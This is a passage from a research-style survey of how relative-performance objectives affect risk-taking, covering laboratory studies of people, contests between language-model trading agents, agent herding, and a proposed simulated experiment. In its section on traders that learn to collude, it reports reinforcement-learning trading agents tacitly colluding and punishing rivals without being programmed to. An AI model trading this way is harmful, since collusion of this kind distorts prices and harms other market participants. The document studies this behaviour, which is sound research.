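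If professionals have CARA utility, the result for them puts an upper bound on how competitive they are. The members of each group apparently traded the same asset, in which case competition would multiply their holdings by 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the competition weight. The rise in their average holding from 97% to 105% implies a weight of about 0.07, or as much as about 0.2 allowing for sampling error. A weight of 0.5 would have pushed the average holding close to the 200% limit.

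The small effect is also consistent with power utility and comparison by ratio. A lone investor with log utility (a risk tolerance of 1) would put about 83% of their wealth in this risky asset. Without a ranking, the professionals put in 97%, which implies a risk tolerance of about 1.2. Comparison by ratio hardly changes the holding of agents whose risk tolerance is near 1.

An earlier draft by Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016), also titled *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, found a significant rise in the average holding, from 88% among 48 professionals without a ranking to 104% among 84 with one. The final sample had 78 people without a ranking and 102 with one. If it includes everyone from the draft, the people added later showed the opposite pattern, holding roughly 110% without a ranking and less than 90% with one. The average effect of an unpaid ranking is therefore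 too uncertain to support a strong conclusion.

### Who responds to the ranking

The evidence that professionals respond to their rank is stronger. Lindner and colleagues found that professionals shown an anonymous ranking held 5.1 percentage points more of the risky asset for each place lower they ranked. That implies a difference of about 25 points between first and last place, although the paper's text gives a figure of more than 30. Rank had no significant effect on students' risk-taking unless the experimenters also announced the winner or loser.

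In the draft, professionals in first place held about 95% whether or not they saw a ranking. Those in the bottom three places held 116% to 120% if they saw the ranking, about 30 percentage points more than those in the same places who did not. Laggards therefore took more risk when they saw the ranking, but leaders did not take less. Leaders would have taken less if they had cared only about keeping first place.

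The unranked groups are an important control because low rank can result from earlier risk-taking. After the risky asset falls, for example, the people who held the most of it tend to be at the bottom. In the unranked groups, Kirchler and colleagues found no significant relation between where participants would have ranked and how much risk they took next.

Kirchler and colleagues also tested paying participants by rank. The top three shared the whole group's final wealth, with half going to the winner, a third to the runner-up and a sixth to third place. The other three got nothing. In the draft, professionals held 111% on average under this scheme, significantly more than the 88% without a ranking but not significantly more than the 104% with a ranking that did not affect pay. The published study again found that tournament pay raised average risk-taking among professionals, mainly because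 of those who were behind. Students who were behind also took more risk when rank affected their pay.

Even apart from the effect of rank, the experiments do not fit CARA utility well. After a 10% gain, the share of wealth in the risky asset should fall by about 9 percentage points under CARA utility and stay the same under CRRA utility. In Lindner and colleagues' data, professionals' share falls by about 4.5 points after such a gain, halfway between the two predictions.

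These experiments cannot show whether people would short an asset to hedge against their rivals. Participants could not take short positions, and none of their rivals held one. With a positive premium, the CARA model therefore predicts only larger holdings.

The rank effect could still matter to investors whose money professionals manage. Kirchler and colleagues found it both when participants invested for themselves and when the returns went to their families. Lindner and colleagues suggest that regulators consider restricting rank information because it may lead professionals to take more risk than their clients can bear. To be effective, the restriction would have to cover private rankings, since announcing rankings publicly added little to professionals' risk-taking.

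### A richer or poorer peer

Rank can influence people even when they have only one peer and nobody will learn how they did. Schwerter (2013), in *Social Reference Points and Risk Taking*, told participants that a peer would receive a fixed payment of either €8 or €2. Each participant then chose a chance q of winning a lottery that paid

16.5 − 13.5q

euros for a win and nothing otherwise. They could take a certain €3, a 50% chance of €9.75 or a 2% chance of €16.23, for example. The peer never learned what the participant chose or earned.

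The 34 men whose peer received €8 chose lotteries with an average winning chance of 63%, compared with 73% for the 33 men whose peer received €2. A lottery with a 63% chance of winning pays almost exactly €8, so it is the safest lottery that can match the richer peer's payment. Men with the poorer peer could guarantee finishing ahead by taking the €3.

The men with the richer peer also chose lotteries close to the one with the highest expected payment, which has a 61% chance of winning. The expected payment of a lottery with a 73% chance is about 20 cents lower. Comparison with a richer peer can therefore increase a cautious person's expected earnings, and it can do the same for the owner of a trading agent that is too cautious.

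This result conflicts with CARA utility, under which a fixed payment to a peer would not affect the participant's choice. The experiment doesn't test whether people hedge against their rivals, because the peer's payment involved no risk.

The published version of *Social Reference Points and Risk Taking* again finds that people make less cautious choices when their peers earn more. It explains this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, in this case the peer's income. The study rules out some other explanations, including that participants simply fixed on the number they had just seen.

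*Mean-field game of mean-variance portfolio optimization with peer-based risk aversion* cites Schwerter's research to support its assumption about leaders and laggards. But both groups in Schwerter's main experiment had a peer, so the difference in risk-taking between them could mean that a poorer peer makes people cautious, that a richer one makes them bold, or both.

People do not always take more risk when they are behind. In an experiment by Linde and Sonnemans, participants were more cautious when they could at best equal a peer than when they were certain to do at least as well as the peer. In the first case, taking risks could not put them ahead, whereas in Schwerter's experiment it could. This difference suggests that people take extra risk when it gives them a chance to overtake someone, not simply because they are behind.

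### What people know about their rivals

Pay for relative performance can make people more cautious. *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants worked on a task under competitive or non-competitive pay. Participants with competitive pay took significantly less risk than those with non-competitive pay when they had no information about their peers, but more risk when they could see their peers' actions or results.

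The CARA model doesn't explain why competitive pay made uninformed participants more cautious. In the model, an agent who knew nothing about its rivals in a large population would hold its Merton position.

Peers can also influence people's attitude to risk directly. *Mean-field game of mean-variance portfolio optimization with peer-based risk aversion* cites a study by Ahern, Duchin and Shumway in which people's risk aversion moved towards the average of their peers. This would make bold people more cautious and cautious people bolder, so comparison could change many people's choices but leave average risk-taking much the same.

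Some of these changes can be missed if risk is measured only by standard deviation. In a draft paper, Kirchler and colleagues describe an experiment by Dijk and colleagues with assets whose return distributions differed mainly in shape. Students who were behind mostly chose assets with a small chance of a large gain, while those who were ahead preferred assets with a small chance of a large loss. Both choices make sense for someone who cares about rank, because a student who is behind needs a large gain to catch up, while one who is ahead can usually stay there with small gains.

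### Testing whether people would short a rising stock

Liang and colleagues know of no direct evidence on whether people short a rising stock because of their peers. They suggest that researchers look for it in markets or the laboratory.

In a simple laboratory test, participants would choose a position between €200 short and €200 long in a stock with a positive premium. A computerized rival would hold a fixed position in it, either €100 long or €100 short. Participants would receive a fixed payment large enough to cover any losses, plus their own gain minus half of the rival's.

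A CARA participant would do best to hold their Merton position plus half of the rival's. Someone who would hold €40 alone should therefore hold €90 against the long rival and short €10 against the short one. Switching the rival from long to short should lower every participant's position by €100, whatever their risk tolerance, unless they reach the limit on their holdings. The experimenter could thus test the prediction without measuring risk tolerance.

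That experiment would show whether people hedge when their pay rewards them for it. To find out whether they hedge just because they care how they compare with their peers, the experimenter could replace the computer with a person and pay participants only for their own gains, while still showing them how much the other person had made.

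## What do AI trading agents do when they are scored against one another?

AI trading agents often buy and sell the same assets at the same time, but the best-known contests between them do not show whether scoring agents against one another makes them take more risk. These contests rank the agents publicly, but the agents' only goal may be to make money. One contest included a version in which the agents saw their rank and tried to come first. That version changed both the agents' goal and their information, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated.

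### Contests between language models

Most of these contests use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A program sends the model market data and the state of its account, then carries out the trades the model chooses.

In October 2025, the AI lab Nof1 started a contest called Alpha Arena, described in its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on the price of a cryptocurrency rising or falling. Every two to three minutes, each model could open a position, close one or wait. All six had the same instructions and data, and their only goal was to maximize profit. Each also saw its own Sharpe ratio. Nof1's published example prompt contains the model's own account but nothing about its rivals. In the CARA game, these instructions correspond to a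 competition weight θ of zero, even though spectators were following a leaderboard.

*把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网), gives the results after 17 days of trading with leverage of up to 20 times. Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%. On average, the six models lost 28%.

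Other contests have produced very different rankings. In Rallies Arena, each model traded stocks with $100,000 of virtual money. 吳 (2026) reports in *AI交易成績驚豔 美國AI模型大勝標普500指數* that ChatGPT came first with a gain of 78% over six months and Qwen came last with a loss of 28%, almost the reverse of their places in Alpha Arena. The model versions and markets differed, so the reversal has several possible causes. In a six-week contest described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, Qwen led, as it had in Alpha Arena, with a gain of nearly 10% from trading currencies, metals and a US stock index. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such arenas and that the median model made money in only two.

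Luck explains part of these differences. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models on past US stock prices, in 91 runs overall. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If the results follow a normal distribution, the seed alone gives each run a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. In a contest between six equally good models, the winner would therefore finish about 12 points ahead of last place on average. The gap in Alpha Arena was 85 points, but the models there traded with leverage, which magnifies the effects of both luck and skill.

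Some researchers use simulated or more controlled markets instead. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) place different language models inside different trading programs to find out whether the model or the program matters more for performance. In *Agent Trading Arena*, Ma, Du and colleagues built a virtual stock market in which the agents' own orders move prices and one agent's gain is another's loss. Such a market cannot be used to test the relative-performance objective, because if gains and losses always add up to zero, the agents' average wealth never changes and a CARA agent has nothing to hedge.

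### When the models could see their rank

Nof1 came closest to testing the effect of comparison in Season 1.5 of Alpha Arena, which ran from November 20 to early December 2025. Eight models traded contracts that track large US technology stocks and the Nasdaq index. Each model had a separate $10,000 account for each of the contest's four versions.

ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes the four versions. In one, Situational Awareness, the models could follow their rivals' results and see their own rank. Lu's *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* adds that the goal in this version was to rank first. The table shows the returns of Grok 4.20, the most successful model. The figure for Situational Awareness comes from Sina and the other three from the website Aigazine.

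| Version | What was special about it | Return of Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| New Baseline | News, more market data and a memory | 0.48% |
| Monk Mode | Emphasis on preserving capital and trading less | 3.66% |
| Max Leverage | High leverage on every trade | 1.93% |
| Situational Awareness | Rivals' results and own rank visible, with the goal of coming first | 34.59% |

The four returns average 10.2%, while Sina reports 12.11% for Grok's accounts combined, so the two outlets probably took their figures at slightly different times. Only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit, and together the 32 lost about a third of their money.

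Neither Grok's return over two weeks nor its number of trades shows how large its positions were, so neither can establish that it took more risk once it could see its rivals. Grok made only 158 trades in Situational Awareness, compared with 1,418 for Qwen in one run, but a trader who rarely trades can still hold a very large position. Sina notes that the contest cannot show whether Grok traded so little because it saw the ranking or because of the market.

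Position sizes would be better evidence. According to Sina, Nof1 has published every prompt, chain of reasoning and order from Season 1.5, so researchers could compare each model's average position size in New Baseline and in Situational Awareness. Lu analyzes the contest's records but excludes the version with rankings, considering it irrelevant to how well the models trade.

Even a full comparison would be weak evidence, because each model had only one account per version. If the ranking had no effect, each model would be equally likely to hold larger or smaller positions when it could see its rank, and at least seven of the eight models would move in the same direction about 7% of the time. All eight moving the same way would be more convincing, since the chance of that is under 1%, but the accounts' results were not independent because they traded the same few stocks in the same two weeks.

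The contest also rewarded rank, which should make trailing models take more risk and leading models less, so the average trading position might hardly change. A useful analysis would have to look at each model's trading position together with its rank that day.

### Herding without a relative objective

AI agents can crowd into the same assets even if nobody asks them to beat each other. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on two fleets of agents that trade for members of the public. In the first, one language model, Qwen3-235B, managed 3,505 accounts that users had funded with real money. For three weeks in early 2026, it traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that start as jokes and have very unstable prices.

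Barton and colleagues found that 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same coin within a single hour on March 1. They also counted 3,878 episodes in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. The agents' portfolios grew more alike. For an average pair, the coins that both held rose from 30% of the coins that either held at the start to 47% at the end. The median account lost about half its value.

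Herding of this kind raises the group's overall risk even if no agent takes a larger position. Suppose each agent holds $100 of one coin with a yearly volatility of 80%, and the 12 coins move independently. If the agents are spread evenly over the coins, their average wealth has a standard deviation of $23. If they all pick the same coin, the standard deviation is $80.

Barton and colleagues did not vary whether the agents were compared with one another, so the herding cannot be attributed to competition. The agents shared a model, a list of coins and a set of prompts, which could produce the same pattern at θ = 0. Shared models may also narrow the range of behaviour in other settings. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in simplified AI development races and finds that the models choose more extreme policies.

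Financial regulators worry about the same mechanism. In April 2025, the Bank of England warned that firms using similar AI models could take increasingly similar positions and react alike in a crisis, which would amplify price swings. The Bank did not claim to have measured this risk.

### Traders that learn to collude

Learning agents may also trade less aggressively than we would expect from competitors. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulate a few informed traders that use reinforcement learning, which means they try different trades and repeat those that earned the most. The traders earn more than they would if they competed, although they cannot communicate and nobody programmed them to cooperate.

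Dou, Goldstein and Ji trace the traders' restraint to two mechanisms. In some markets, the traders learn to hold back and to punish a rival when the price suggests that it has traded too much. In others, a few bad results from aggressive trading mistakenly teach all of them to avoid it permanently, and they all profit because they all hold back.

These simulations reward each trader for its own profit, so they do not test the relative-performance objective. But they suggest an effect that the CARA game leaves out because its agents cannot move prices. If two traders each maximize their own profit minus the average of both, one trader's score is always the exact opposite of the other's, so they have nothing to gain by holding back together. Relative rewards could therefore break up this kind of collusion and make the traders trade more aggressively, for a reason other than hedging.

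### What plays the part of θ?

The competition weight is easiest to identify when a programmer writes it into the reward. Guo and colleagues did this with reinforcement-learning agents, which came fairly close to the equilibrium. We cannot infer from that result what a language model does when given a goal in words.

If the agent is a language model, the instruction "maximize your profit" corresponds to θ = 0, and "maximize your profit minus half of the average profit" to θ = 0.5. The instruction "finish first" does not correspond to any value of θ.

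A model might also take its rivals' results into account when its instructions do not mention them. *neuralFOMO* (2025) describes a test for this in which eight language models choose among four ways of allocating points to themselves and another model. They then learn whether they are ahead or behind, and whether the gap is small or large, and may change their choice. A similar test could estimate θ. Suppose a model can choose 10 points each for itself and a peer, or 12 for itself and 18 for the peer. If it subtracts a share θ of the peer's points from its own, it will choose the equal split only if θ is above 0.25. Varying the points would narrow the estimate, though the results would be misleading if the model favors equal splits for their own sake.

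Competition for customers can also make a group of agents take more risk over many rounds, even if every agent has θ = 0 and none changes its behaviour. If customers move their money to whichever agent tops a leaderboard, the agents that survive will tend to be the risky ones. For example, suppose eight agents make independent bets with no expected gain, and four of them bet twice as much as the others. One of those four will come first about 74% of the time. One of them will also come last about 74% of the time, but customers who look only at the winner will not notice.

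### Do language models have a risk tolerance?

Models differ in how much risk they take under the same instructions. In Alpha Arena, Nof1 found that Qwen consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini's, and that Claude rarely shorted. These differences may not reflect a stable risk tolerance, δ, because small changes in wording also had large effects on behaviour.

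The settings around a model may matter more than the model itself. Barton and colleagues' second fleet has several hundred agents trading about 100 contracts, mostly with simulated money. Users set a risk slider from 1 to 5, and each step up raises the agents' chosen leverage by about 0.4. When users name a leverage in their written instructions, the agents follow it closely. Market conditions and the agents' recent profits affect leverage much less.

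However, leverage is a poor measure of risk in these markets. It is the ratio of a position's value to the cash set aside for it, and an agent may set aside only a small part of its account. Over four days in August 2026, the agents' median leverage was 5, but their median exposure was about a tenth of the account. To measure π, researchers need the dollar value of the position.

The dollar values of the agents' positions do not fit the CARA model. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 positions into six equal groups by the asset's volatility over the previous 24 hours. The median position was $3,500 in the least volatile group and $5,000 in the most volatile, where volatility was 5.7 times as high. If the premium were the same in both groups, the Merton position in the most volatile group would be about 1/32 of that in the least volatile. To explain the actual positions, an agent's risk tolerance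 would have to be about 46 times as high in the most volatile markets as in the calmest. Even if the agents expected the premium to rise in proportion to volatility, their risk tolerance would have to be eight times as high.

Asking the agents to work out how far the price could move before they lost their position did not change the position sizes they chose, and they lost their positions more often than agents that had not done the calculation. Similarly, Lu reports that DeepSeek's average leverage in Alpha Arena was 9.4 in both New Baseline and Monk Mode, even though Monk Mode stressed caution.

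The models' choices also vary when the situation stays the same. Barton and colleagues gave models each situation three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed what it bought or sold in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in roughly 90% to 95%. The changes did not make the results measurably worse, so the models may have been choosing between options they could not tell apart. But a formula that gives one best holding for each situation can describe at most the average of these choices.

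How much a model earns by taking risks also depends on its rivals. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares games among copies of one model with games among different models. In mixed games, the more aggressive GPT-5.4 won 31% of the time, while the more cautious Gemini and Qwen won 8% and 12%. GPT-5.4's average winnings per victory fell from 413 to 130. The competition term, however, depends on whether a model changes its risk-taking in response to its rivals.

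Finally, the models don't bear the losses from their trades. Nof1 supplied the money in Alpha Arena and bore the losses, and the memecoin fleet's users bore theirs. A model has no wealth to protect. In the CARA game, an agent's holding stays finite because the agent is averse to falling far behind. A language model is limited in this way only to the extent that its training or instructions supply a substitute for that aversion.

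### Shared models, data and screens

Stock-picking models are heavily exposed to common shocks. Wang found that movements in the whole market and in broad types of stocks accounted for a median of 78% of the models' returns. The models' individual picks did no better than randomly chosen stocks from the same sector. The 78% figure suggests that own shocks would do little to limit competition among such agents, but it is a share of returns, not variance, so it cannot be used directly as R in the formula for ψ.

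AI agents can have a second kind of common shock, which comes from their own decisions. If a thousand agents misread the same news in the same way and all buy the same asset, average wealth then depends on that asset. An agent with θ above zero would have to buy it too to keep up. Herding and the relative objective therefore reinforce each other, because the hedge is θ times the group's exposure.

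Using different models might not prevent herding. Barton and colleagues' agents see a list of the three assets that have gained the most. They buy the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list leaves out. The two assets are otherwise alike, so the list causes the difference. About 47% of all purchases and short sales are in the nine assets that the agents' screens display, compared with 9% if the agents chose at random. Agents that give unstable answers can still herd if they all choose from the same short list.

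### An experiment that would isolate the objective

None of the contests and studies described here changes only the objective. A simulated market would make that possible, because the experimenter knows the true premium and can repeat each situation many times.

The first step would be to test the agent alone. The test would give it a stock with a premium of 6% and a volatility of 20%, and score it on its average profit minus the variance of that profit divided by $200, which corresponds to δ = $100. The agent should hold $150 of the stock, and cut that to $37.50 if the volatility doubles. An agent that fails this test is not maximizing the CARA objective, and the model can predict at most the direction of its later choices.

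The second step would add a computer-controlled rival, as in the laboratory test proposed for people, but with a fixed position of $400, either long or short. The experimenter would separately vary whether the agent can see the rival's position and whether half of the rival's profit counts against the agent. When the position is hidden, the agent knows only that long and short are equally likely. The table gives the holdings the CARA model predicts.

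| What counts | Rival's position | Rival long $400 | Rival short $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | Hidden | $150 | $150 |
| Own profit | Visible | $150 | $150 |
| Own profit minus half the rival's | Hidden | $150 | $150 |
| Own profit minus half the rival's | Visible | $350 | −$50 |

In the bottom right cell, the agent shorts a stock that it expects to rise. If the agent is simply imitating its rival, its holding will also follow the rival's in the second row, where only its own profit counts. The effect of the objective is how much more the holding moves in the last row than in the second.

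Giving some agents a head start would help show whether they are pursuing this objective or a prize for rank. A CARA agent would hold the same amount of the risky asset whether it began ahead or behind. An agent rewarded only for finishing first would move towards its rival's position when ahead and away from it when behind.

The experimenter should compare positions rather than profits. If positions vary between runs with a standard deviation of $200, 16 runs of each kind would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference between $150 and $350. Detecting it from profits would take more than 300 simulated years of each kind. Each instruction would also need several wordings, and some groups should receive identical instructions to show how much results differ by chance. In one of Barton and colleagues' tests, groups with identical prompts ended about $3,500 apart.

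In the last step, 100 copies of a model would trade against each other, each scored on its own profit minus half of the others' average profit. The CARA model predicts that each copy will hold $300 of stock if they all trade the same one, $221 if they trade separate stocks with σ = 16% and ν = 12%, and $150 if the separate stocks have no common shock. Starting from $150, agents trading the same stock would need about six rounds of best replies to come within 1% of the equilibrium, so the trial should let them revise their positions at least six times.

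The version with separate stocks would also show whether copies of one model behave like independent competitors. If each copy takes the others' choices as given, it should hold $221. But a copy might assume that the others will reach the same conclusion, and so choose the holding that is best if they all adopt it, which is $144. Competition would then slightly reduce risk-taking, since each copy would hold $150 if it traded alone.
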